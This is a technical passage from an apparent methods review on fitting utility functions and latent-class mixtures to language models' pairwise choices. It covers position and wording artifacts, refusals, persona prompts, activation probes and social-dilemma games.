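| Mixed logit | 0.739 | −0.450 | 0.335 | −1.284 |

On the log score, the mixtures are slightly worse for trips and slightly better for vaccines. These differences are much smaller than the gains in fit. On the data used for fitting, the mixed logit's log-likelihood was higher than that of the model with fixed tastes by 986 for trips and 1,475 for vaccines.

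Most of that fit came from the resemblance between each person's choices. When each person (or context) keeps the same tastes throughout, the log-likelihood is a sum of forecasts that each use the earlier choices:

$$\ln L_c = \sum_t \ln P(y_{ct} \mid y_{c1}, \dots, y_{c,t-1}).$$

In the example with two classes, the mixture gives four a's in a row a probability of $0.55 \times 0.66 \times 0.74 \times 0.77 \approx 0.21$, while the single utility gives them $0.55^4 \approx 0.09$. To measure this advantage, Hess and van Cranenburgh recalculated each fitted mixture's log-likelihood, forecasting each choice without the person's earlier choices. For vaccines, the mixed logit lost 1,375 points of its 1,475-point gain over fixed tastes. For trips, it lost 1,114 points and ended up 128 points behind fixed tastes. All 14 mixtures they fitted across the two data sets lost more than 90% of their gain.

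A mixture can predict single choices worse than a model with fixed tastes if it exaggerates how much people differ. Travellers often return by the same means of transport they set out with, and stable tastes may not fully explain this. The mixed logit can reproduce this pattern only by changing the spread of tastes. When Hess and van Cranenburgh refitted the mixtures to single choices, ignoring which ones came from the same person, all 14 gave new people's choices a higher average probability, and 12 had a better log score.

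A language model that follows its own earlier answers could distort fitted classes in the same way. If the classes predict the first answers in new contexts worse than a single utility function does, some of the persistence in the model's answers probably comes from something other than differences in utility. Longer contexts increase the risk of distortion. With ten trips per person, the mixed logit still scored better than a model with fixed tastes on single choices in the fitted data, but with fifteen trips it scored worse.

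Mixtures predicted clearly better than fixed tastes once they could use a person's earlier choices. After three observed trips by a new person, the average predicted probability of the choice on the fourth rose from 0.725 to 0.815 for the mixed logit and from 0.752 to 0.791 for the latent classes, compared with 0.762 for fixed tastes. In the vaccine data, using five earlier choices to predict the sixth improved the log score from −1.315 to −1.080 for the mixed logit and from −1.318 to −1.169 for the latent classes, compared with −1.355 for fixed tastes.

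A single utility with fixed preferences can't use earlier choices to predict later ones, as a mixture can, so comparing the two favors the mixture. For a language model, a fairer comparison is with a single utility that has an extra term for the previous answer. If this utility predicts later answers in new contexts as well as the mixture does, the mixture's classes don't improve prediction.

### Good predictions from the wrong components

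The mixture that predicts best may still describe its components wrongly. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, analysed 20 lottery choices by each of 84 students. They compared expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two, with several formulas for the errors. The best predictor, both in and out of sample, was a mixture with normally distributed errors that grew with the range of utilities on offer. It attributed about 32% of choices to expected utility. Replacing the normal errors with logit errors, scaled in the same way, reduced that share to about 6%.

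Without the scaling, expected utility's share was 14% with normal errors and 85% with logit errors. In both fits, however, the larger component was risk-averse and the smaller one was risk-seeking. The two fits therefore seem to describe much the same split in the choices, with the names of the theories swapped.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found a more general conflict between predicting choices and identifying what produced them. It simulated answers to an odd-one-out task from each of twenty models and checked whether the model that generated the answers also fitted them best. Giving the models more freedom to adapt to the data improved their predictions of real answers but made it harder to identify the source of the simulated ones. An analyst can run the same check by simulating choices from the fitted single utility and from the fitted mixture, then measuring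 how often the model that generated the choices is also the better predictor of held-out ones.

### From choices to the quality of work

Utilities that accurately predict one kind of choice may not predict other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined this in seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The options were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of the pairs in each domain, and the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices on those pairs with 94.4% accuracy on average.

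The split makes this a fairly easy test, because every option in a held-out pair can still appear in many of the pairs used for fitting. Some held-out questions were also easy regardless of the split. In the religion domain, for example, the number of people saved ranged from one to 1,000, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with that number.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the same utilities act as incentives. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, one entry was written for an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

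| Comparison | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the high-utility outcomes ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 model-task combinations showed a significant advantage. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays reliably helped. The appeals for effort rule out the explanation that the models were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. A small effect is still possible, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

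They conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models. A second utility function might instead govern the models' writing. But it would have to be nearly flat across these outcomes, since none of them reliably improved the work, and such a function is hard to distinguish from having no preference. Or the fitted ranking may describe only how the models answer forced choices between two outcomes. The high held-out accuracy can't rule this out because the held-out questions had the same format.

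The preferences may also be real but affect what the models choose to do rather than how well they do it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a supporting study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The competition prompt may also have weakened any incentive by telling the models to focus only on the task, although harmful outcomes lowered quality despite a similar instruction.

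A more direct test would let the model choose which of two equally difficult essays to write, with a different outcome randomly assigned to each. If the fitted utilities predicted which essay it chose but not how well it wrote, the model's preferences over outcomes would affect its choices but not its effort. If they predicted neither, the ranking would more likely be an artifact of the original questions.

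## Prompt artifacts that look like extra utilities

A mixture model can split the choices of a system with one utility function into two opposed classes. This happens when the model omits a factor other than preference, such as a tendency to pick the first option, whose effect on the answers varies with context.

### How one utility becomes two classes

Suppose a language model prefers a to b by 0.4 in log-odds, and coming first in the prompt adds 1.5 to an option.

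| | Log-odds of choosing a | Share choosing a |
|---|---|---|
| a comes first | 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 | 87% |
| a comes second | 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1 | 25% |
| Average of the two shares | 0.24 | 56% |
| No position bias | 0.4 | 60% |

An analyst asks four wordings of this question in each of 200 contexts. Option a always comes first in half of the contexts and second in the other half. If the analyst ignores the order, a two-class fit finds one class in which the system picks option a 87% of the time and another in which it does so 25% of the time. The second class raises the log-likelihood by about 68, and BIC requires a gain of only about 7. In 93% of contexts, however, the more probable class is the one that matches the order of the options. The fit gives no sign of this, since both classes are large and their choice rates clearly differ.

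### What averaging over orders repairs

When Mazeika and colleagues sampled pairs on which the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o usually leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", whatever the options were. The usual remedy is to average the answers from both orders, so that a model that always picks the same letter counts as indifferent. If every context contains both orders equally often, the two false classes in the example also disappear.

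Averaging keeps the better option ahead but understates the strength of the preference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for nearly equal options, averaging multiplies the true difference in log-odds by about

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(\beta/2),$$

where $\beta$ is the position bonus and $D$ is how much more often the first of two equal options wins than the second. A bonus of 1.5 gives $D = 0.64$ and a factor of 0.60, which turns 0.4 into 0.24. They tested the formula on language models that judged which of two responses was better. One judge, Llama-4-Scout, seemed almost twice as sensitive to quality once the fit included its position bias (0.67 instead of 0.36). Across four datasets with 65,208 judgments in all, adding a position term cut the prediction error on held-out prompts, measured by log loss, by 14 to 23%.

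This shrinkage looks like noise. If two prompt templates produce the same utilities but different amounts of position bias, the averaged data will appear to contain two classes that differ in scale.

The shrinkage is also uneven, which can create false classes even within one template. Suppose a beats b by 2 and b beats c by 2, with the same bonus of 1.5. After averaging, a beats b and b beats c 80% of the time each, and a beats c 96% of the time. A logit that matches the first two figures predicts 94% for the third. A mixture of two equally common classes, with the class redrawn for each answer, can match all three exactly. In both classes, a has a utility of 1.59 and c has a utility of −1.59, but b has a utility of 0.87 in one class and −0.87 in the other. An analyst with enough data would prefer this mixture, although there is only one utility function.

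A model that always picks the same letter isn't necessarily indifferent between the options. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to choose between wall colours for a child's room and between job applicants. They grouped the options into four tiers of quality. At temperature zero, every model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier of colours. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and tier showed a significant preference for one colour, so the position bias had been hiding weak preferences. The example above would behave in the same way. At temperature zero the first option always wins, because the position bias of 1.5 is larger than the utility difference of 0.4, but at temperature 1 a wins 56% of the time across both orders. Position may matter most when options are close, as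 Buchanan and Foster found, but a model can still prefer one of two close options.

Yin and colleagues also found that the models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. A single order term can miss this completely. If the first position adds 1.5 for a good pair (a and b) and subtracts 1.5 for a poor pair (c and d), the fitted term is close to zero. Yet the model will tend to choose a and d when a is listed before b and c before d, and b and c when both orders are reversed. Persistent utilities would produce the same pattern of linked answers.

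*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) argues that when the order is random, including one position term or many in a model hardly changes the estimated scores. That is reassuring if the goal is only to estimate utilities, but a count of classes can still be wrong when the order stays fixed within a context.

Averaging over the two orders also hides whether order mattered. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models to compare research ideas, therefore separately reports the pairs whose winner depends on the order. An analyst can do the same with preferences and check whether a second utility function is needed mainly to explain those pairs.

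### Labels, wordings and languages

Option labels cause the same problem, and an analyst can easily confuse their effect with that of position. If the first option is always "A", a bonus of 1.5 could be 1.0 for coming first and 0.5 for the letter. Labelling the first option "B" in half of the prompts separates the two effects.

Several such biases can operate together. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of item, they showed each model 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 paraphrases of questions like "Which of these two names do you prefer?", for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for order, alphabetical position, length, popularity and other features.

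The order effect varied by model and by subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51 to 57% of the time. GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two names 51% of the time but the first of two cities only 39% of the time. Data that mix subjects would therefore need more than one order term per model.

Wording also mattered. When asked which name it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet, apparently because it took the question as a request to sort. In an earlier dataset that covered every pair, Blumer and colleagues counted the choices that contradicted the best single ranking. For numbers, only 0.2% of choices did so with this wording, compared with a third when the question asked which number the model "personally" fancied. A model can therefore score high on coherence while answering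 a different question. If some contexts use the sorting question and others don't, a latent class fit may produce a small, extremely consistent class that ranks names alphabetically.

Wording accounted for between 1 and 20% of the variance in outcomes, depending on the model and the subject. The effect of wording on Gemini 3 Flash's choices between numbers and between names was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Wordings that favoured the first of two names also tended to favour the first of two cities. This pattern can help identify template biases, because they should persist when the subject changes.

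Language can divide contexts in the same way if an analyst pools prompts in several languages. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages and also varied the labels, punctuation and phrasing. The utility rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. The models' utilities are therefore unlikely to change wholesale between versions, but the correlations could be high even if a few options were ranked differently or the choices were noisier in some versions.

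Some prompt artifacts produce distinct clusters of choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the time horizon in a question about investments. One version of Qwen3-4B changed its choices gradually with the horizon. The choices of another version, which can't reason before answering, fell into three separate modes biased by the order of the options. Someone who counted the modes without checking for the effect of order could easily report three utility functions.

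### Forced choices, neutral answers and refusals

A forced choice makes a model favour one option even if it would otherwise decline to. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this on a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both directions and three times each. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

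Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the response format. The experiment does show that the format can decide whether a ranking appears at all. But it doesn't show that the forced ranking is arbitrary, because one utility function can produce both results. Let $d$ be the difference in utility and suppose the model says "no preference" unless one side is ahead by a threshold $t$:

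$$P(i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-t)}}, \qquad P(j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d+t}}.$$

The remaining probability goes to the neutral answer. With $d = 0.4$, the model picks option i in 60% of forced choices, where the threshold $t$ is 0. With $t = 8$, it gives the neutral answer 99.9% of the time. GPT-4o may also have learned to say that all lives are equal, regardless of what it would choose if forced. An analyst who pools forced choices with choices that allow a neutral answer should add a one-parameter threshold before adding a second utility function.

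Allowing neutral answers can also change how closely two sets of preferences seem to agree. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model directly which of two values mattered more, and the other was inferred from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When both tasks forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2, which might suggest one utility function for talking about values and another for acting on them. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the direct questions also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and those answers were dropped. Much of the apparent conflict had come from comparisons on which the model had no firm view.

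When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlations for many models fell to zero or below. This isn't good evidence of opposed utilities either, because few decisive answers were left to rank. Even in the direct questions, the models gave neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. Of the two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" fits the threshold model, but "Depends" suggests that the preference changes with something the question left out. The analyst can supply the missing detail and see whether the answer changes.

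Analysts also tend to drop refusals. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), Claude refused every time it had to choose between identical candidates, and ChatGPT sometimes did. Dropping these refusals makes a model look more decisive than it is. Refusals can also depend on preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that five models refused more often when a task involved an entity they liked less.

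Suppose a model would pick option a over option b 80% of the time, but under one template it refuses in half of the cases where it would have picked b. Option a's share of the remaining answers is then 80/90, or 89%. Under a template with no refusals, its share is still 80%, and a mixture model may treat the difference as two classes. It's better to record a refusal as a third outcome and fit its probability separately for each template.

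### Checks before accepting a second class

**Add order and template terms to the single-utility model.** If option i comes first and the prompt uses template $t$, let

$$\ln\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \lambda_t\,(u_i-u_j)+\beta_t.$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the position bonus under that template, and $\lambda_t$ lets the amount of noise differ between templates. With 50 options and eight templates, this model has 64 free parameters, compared with 99 for two unrelated utility functions. In the opening example it recovers the true values of 0.4 and 1.5, and a second class only improves the fit to noise. The two-class model should include the same terms. If the bias might depend on the options, as Yin and colleagues found, the model should let the position bonus vary with their average utility.

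The design must allow these terms to be estimated. *DIAL* (2026) shows that an order effect can be separated from the utilities unless some set of utilities could produce the same effect on every pair shown. If the analyst shows only a before b and b before c, utilities that fall by 1.5 at each step look exactly like a position bonus of 1.5. Adding a before c distinguishes the two, because the utility difference would be 3 while the position bonus would still be 1.5. Showing every pair in both orders is safer, since it reveals the order effect directly.

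If two classes remain, the analyst can calculate how likely each context is to belong to each class, then test whether order, labels, template or language predicts class membership. Shuffling these features across contexts many times shows how well they would seem to predict it by chance. The analyst can also use the same templates to ask about an unrelated subject. If the system favours the first of two numbers in the same contexts where it favours parrots, the class probably describes a response habit.

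The analyst should collect fresh answers with templates that played no part in the first fit, then refit the model and check whether it finds classes with similar utilities and weights. The new templates need to be very different from the original ones. Blumer and colleagues generated all 50 of their wordings by paraphrasing one question, so holding out ten of them would be a weaker test than using questions that other people wrote from scratch.

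The bootstrap for comparing one class with two also works here, using data simulated from the fitted single-utility model with its order and template terms included. If two classes win in four of 200 simulated data sets, the false-alarm rate is about 2%. If they win in 120, a win on the real data is very little evidence of a second utility. In the opening example, two classes would win almost every time if both fitted models left out order.

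The simulation reproduces only the artifacts built into it, and with enough data, fitting a misspecified model will produce extra classes anyway. It is therefore worth running a second version with a more severe artifact, such as a position bias that reverses for poor options, while the fitted models still assume a constant bias.

### When a framing effect is a change of preference

These checks require deciding which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. The order of the options and the letters labeling them are easy to classify as irrelevant, because they don't change what the model's choice would bring about. But a change in the stakes or in the user's circumstances may be a good reason to choose differently.

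Many framings are harder to classify. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and compared the answers with choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a given principle shifted by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They interpret such shifts as the context activating a different guiding principle.

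Some comparisons that appear to show several utility functions are consistent with just one. In one, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by swerving, which kills one person in one version and two in the other. A single utility function could favour swerving only when it kills one person. In another, the general question is whether people prioritise looks over money in choosing a partner, while the scenario asks the model, playing Kate, which of two men it likes. These are different questions, so one set of values could produce different answers.

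Khan and colleagues' treatment of roles is more debatable. They asked models to rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and regarded the role as a trivial detail that shouldn't affect views on quality. The ratings changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, but a hiring manager might reasonably want something different from a letter than a career coach does.

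Changing the question can also reverse a model's apparent preference between the same options. A LessWrong post, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Asked which of two sales leads to call first, a model would recommend an 80% chance of a $300 job over a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. Asked in a separate session what each lead was worth, it put the higher price on the second. Swapping the order of the leads can't remove this reversal. It could come from two utilities, but the second lead also has the higher expected value ($280 compared with $240), so a cautious model that prices each lead by multiplying its probability by its payoff would give the same answers. Gambles with equal expected values would help separate the two explanations.

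If a framing might matter for a good reason, the analyst can hold its meaning fixed and vary everything else. If ten differently worded descriptions of a business trip all raise what a model will pay for a hotel room, regardless of how the options are ordered or labeled, then the trip itself is affecting the choice. The analyst should then include the trip in the description of the options or fit a utility function that depends on it. If only one of the ten descriptions has the effect, the effect belongs with the template terms.

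An artifact may matter as much as a preference for purposes other than counting utility functions. At temperature 1, one of the models Yin and colleagues tested was 1.5 times as likely to choose one résumé as another, but at temperature 0 its choice depended on which résumé came first. An employer using that model needs to know about the position bias, even though it isn't evidence of a second utility function.

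## What fits to language models show across personas and tasks

When a prompt assigns a persona to a language model, the analyst knows which persona gave each answer and doesn't have to infer classes from the choices. This makes it much easier to test whether one utility function fits the choices in every condition.

### Pooled, separate and partly shared utilities

Suppose an analyst has a language model's choices among $n$ options under $C$ personas. The analyst could fit one utility function to all the personas, a separate one to each, or a shared one that lets the personas differ in some limited way.

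| Model | Utility of option $i$ under persona $c$ | Free parameters | 50 options, 7 personas | 6,000 options, 7 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $u_i$ | $n-1$ | 49 | 5,999 |
| Shared, with different noise | $\lambda_c u_i$ | $(n-1)+(C-1)$ | 55 | 6,005 |
| Shared, with topic deviations | $u_i + d_{c,k(i)}$ | $(n-1)+(C-1)(K-1)$ | 127 | 6,077 |
| Separate | $u_i^{(c)}$ | $C(n-1)$ | 343 | 41,993 |

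Here $\lambda_c$ sets how consistently persona $c$ chooses, and $d_{c,k(i)}$ raises or lowers the utility of every option on the same topic as option $i$. The counts assume $K=14$ topics and use one persona as the reference.

If every option may deviate freely under every persona, the shared model is just the separate one. To avoid this, the analyst can assume that the deviations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. When a persona's own answers suggest a deviation $D$ with standard error $s$, the estimate becomes

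$$\hat d = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,D.$$

When $\tau$ and $s$ are both 0.6, an apparent deviation of 1.2 shrinks to 0.6. The analyst also estimates $\tau$ from the data. An estimate near zero supports a single pooled utility, and a large estimate supports separate ones.

The usual likelihood-ratio test works here because every parameter of the larger model still has a definite value when the simpler model is true, which is not the case with latent classes. The simpler model should be one shared utility function with a different noise level for each persona. Otherwise, a persona that only answers less consistently would count as having a second utility function. With 50 options and seven personas, separate utility functions have 288 more parameters than this shared model, so a gain of about 164 in log-likelihood is significant at the 5% level. Simulating the threshold is safer if many answers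 are nearly certain.

### Seven personas in one model

A persona prompt can serve as a positive control, a deliberate change that any working method should detect. The analyst mixes answers from two personas, removes the labels and looks for latent classes. If the method misses a persona known to be there, the analyst can't trust it when it finds no hidden utilities elsewhere.

Gilg and colleagues studied personas in Gemma-3-27B that would suit this purpose. They used 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose which to complete. They then fitted a separate Thurstonian utility function to the default assistant and to each of six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and an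 evil character who enjoys cruelty.

If two utility functions have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of $r$, they rank a random pair of options in the same order with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Compared utilities | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt and "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.975 | 93% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 67% |
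| Assistant and evil persona | −0.146 | 45% |

The evil persona's ranking is therefore nearly unrelated to the assistant's, not the reverse of it, which would require a correlation of −1. Averaging the two utility functions would order about 73% of pairs correctly for each persona. Estimation error can't account for so large a difference between the two rankings. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the assistant's utilities without one of the five sources of tasks, the new utilities still correlated with the old at 0.93 or more.

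The assistant and the evil persona would disagree on about 13 of the 24 questions in a context, so telling them apart is an easy test. The mathematician and the strategist would disagree on about eight. The "helpful assistant" prompt makes a good negative control, because a method that finds two utilities there is too sensitive. An analyst could also reduce the evil persona's share of contexts to 10% or 5% to find the smallest class the method can detect.

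These correlations are weak evidence of how much a typical persona changes a model's preferences, because Gilg and colleagues chose the personas to be varied. They first tried 15 persona prompts on 500 tasks, then grouped the prompts by their fitted utilities and sampled across the groups.

### Different rankings, partly shared machinery

To see whether the personas use the same internal representation of what is good, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the assistant's utilities:

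$$\hat\mu_i = w^\top x_i + b.$$

The vector $x_i$ records the model's internal activity after it reads task $i$. A persona prompt changes $x_i$ but not the probe's weights $w$, so the same probe can score the same task differently under different personas.

The probe's scores correlated positively with the evil persona's utilities, whereas the correlation should be negative if the probe had only learned the assistant's ranking. The correlation of 0.243 is weak, enough to order only about 58% of pairs correctly. But for all 42 ordered pairs of personas, a probe trained on the first persona predicted the second's utilities better than the first's own utilities did.

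Gilg and colleagues also compared 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a response that fulfilled it. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower under the assistant persona and 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A similar probe on a separate text-reading model, which represents the content of the conversation, scored them lower under both personas. The change in the first probe's scores therefore probably reflects more than the wording of the evil prompt. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed under the evil persona, but the harmful versions still scored lower.

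To test whether this direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activity while it read one task and subtracting it while it read the other. Averaged over the six prompted personas, the steered task's share of choices rose from about 5% at the most negative setting to 95% at the most positive. Steering could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction merely strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

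Explaining the personas' choices therefore requires different utility functions, although a common direction can influence all of those choices. The personas may differ mainly in which tasks produce activity that scores highly along $w$. But the sharing is only partial. Removing the direction left 98 to 99% of the assistant's choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. Steering barely worked in the larger Qwen model, where the swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for it, the assistant's probe correlated with the persona's utilities at −0.10. By contrast, a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transferred to all eleven versions of that model with characters trained into their weights.

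Gilg and colleagues searched the probes' errors for signs of the single agent that some people think underlies every persona, and found "no clear persona-independent preference attractor". After they controlled for the target persona's real utilities, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.672 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, and at 0.293 with the assistant's. The assistant was also no more prominent in the errors than several other personas. This is evidence against an assistant-like agent underlying the other personas, but comparing errors with seven known rankings could miss an agent whose preferences resemble none of them.

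### Preferences and planning in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with 24 persona profiles and with no persona. The models played three social dilemmas for one to five rounds against a partner whose rule was given in the prompt. In the public goods game, players contribute to a common fund. In the collective-risk dilemma, they risk a loss if their combined contributions are too low. In the common-pool dilemma, they draw on a resource that can collapse.

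If $X$ is the model's total earnings, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the environmental outcome, the utility function is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\right\}.$$

The magnitudes of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to 1, which leaves three free preference parameters. Five more describe imperfect decisions: how precisely choices follow values, how much the player discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random. In each round the player chooses a number from 0 to 10, with probability

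$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right]+\frac{\epsilon}{11},$$

where $\omega$ is the probability of looking one round ahead and $\epsilon$ the probability of a random pick.

Abels and colleagues fitted each of the 24 profiles separately, which takes 192 parameters per language model and game. They didn't test models that share some parameters across profiles. Sharing the preferences and letting only the decision parameters vary would take 123 parameters, while sharing the decision parameters and letting only the preferences vary would take 77.

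The decision parameters matter because poor planning can look like a different utility function. Suppose restraint costs a player 3 tokens now and brings 5 units of environmental benefit next round. A player who weights money and the environment equally gains $0.5\times5-0.5\times3=1$ from restraint. If that player considers only the current round, it sees a loss of 1.5 and takes the tokens. An analyst who assumes perfect planning would conclude that its environmental weight is below 3/8, although the true weight is 1/2. A persona that plans less carefully would therefore seem to care less about the environment. Moving the benefit into the current round distinguishes poor planning from a lower environmental weight. The short-sighted player now shows restraint, while a player with an environmental weight of 0.3 still takes the tokens.

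Abels and colleagues' full model predicted choices in scenarios held out from the fit better than a model that kept preferences at the values intended by the persona prompts and fitted only the decision parameters. It also did better than a model with fitted preferences, perfect planning and almost no noise, but this comparison is weak because a model with so little noise assigns a tiny probability to any unexpected choice. A comparison with a perfect planner whose preferences and noise were both fitted would have shown more clearly whether planning errors matter. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't guarantee a unique separation of the two.

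### How closely the fits followed the personas

The fitted preferences broadly matched the intended ones, with correlations across all the preference parameters of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. Many profiles had extreme targets, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Smaller differences were harder to recover. Profiles with intended material weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had almost the same average estimates in the games, 0.471 and 0.484.

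The fitted weights for the same persona could also differ between games. For the profile meant to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. This could be a real change in utility, but restraint in the common-pool dilemma can also raise a player's own earnings. When money and the environment favour the same action, choices are weak evidence of their relative weights. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each persona and game, so the differences could be due to wording.

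Fits from one game still helped to predict choices in another. Without refitting, they were usually at least as accurate as a planner that acted optimally on the intended preferences, and fits from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted the other two games. To test whether one utility function holds across games, an analyst would compare the transferred preferences with preferences refitted in the new game, allowing the decision parameters to change in both cases.

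### Questionnaires that don't predict play

Abels and colleagues also fitted the utility function to 15 standard or newly designed preference tests, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else or paying to retire carbon permits. Without a persona, all three models gave their partner's payoff about the same weight as their own in these tests. But in every game, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero.

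Suppose each token contributed to the public goods game returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4, so contributing is worthwhile if

$$0.7\,\theta_a > 0.4\,(1-\theta_a),$$

or $\theta_a > 0.36$. A player with the weights from the preference tests would contribute, and one with the weights from the games would keep the token.

Planning errors can't explain the whole gap. In the final round, with nothing left to plan for, all three models still earned more for themselves than the fits to the preference tests predicted. Differences in noise don't explain it either, at least for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. If they had the same equal weights but chose with less noise, they would contribute more and earn less for themselves.

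A single set of weights in this formula therefore doesn't fit both kinds of task. The models might have one utility function for questionnaires and another for games. Or they might have a single utility function that includes something the formula leaves out, such as a norm of fairness that applies to dividing money but not to games.

### Looking for classes that nobody supplied

Experiments with personas show that prompts can change a model's utilities, but few studies test whether a model has several without such prompts. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) comes close, using a mixture method to match language models' play in the Prisoner's Dilemma with known strategies rather than utilities. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025) sorted different language models into profiles but only considered between two and six, so it could not have found a single profile.

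The most direct test so far is the latent class model that Chawla and colleagues fitted to each of seven models separately. They summarise the class weights $\pi_k$ as an effective number of classes,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big).$$

Two equal classes give 2, and weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6. The maximum was 5.

| | Moral dilemmas | Isotope half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
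|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

(An asterisk marks a fit whose algorithm did not converge properly.)

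Nine of the 28 fits found essentially one class, and 15 of the other 19 converged on more than one. The highest counts are doubtful because they are close to the limit of five classes, which a misspecified mixture tends to reach. In simulations with known classes, the method worked well with up to three classes but less well with five.

The prompts are a bigger problem. Chawla and colleagues used four for each task, two of which assigned a role, such as a professional comedian for jokes. If the comedian ranks jokes differently from the default assistant, pooling the answers mixes two utilities, and the fit may find two classes even though the prompts fully explain them. The four prompts and two option orders create eight visible conditions. A separate utility for each condition would take 392 parameters, compared with 254 for the five-class mixture. The shared models with fewer parameters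 would also be natural alternatives to the mixture.

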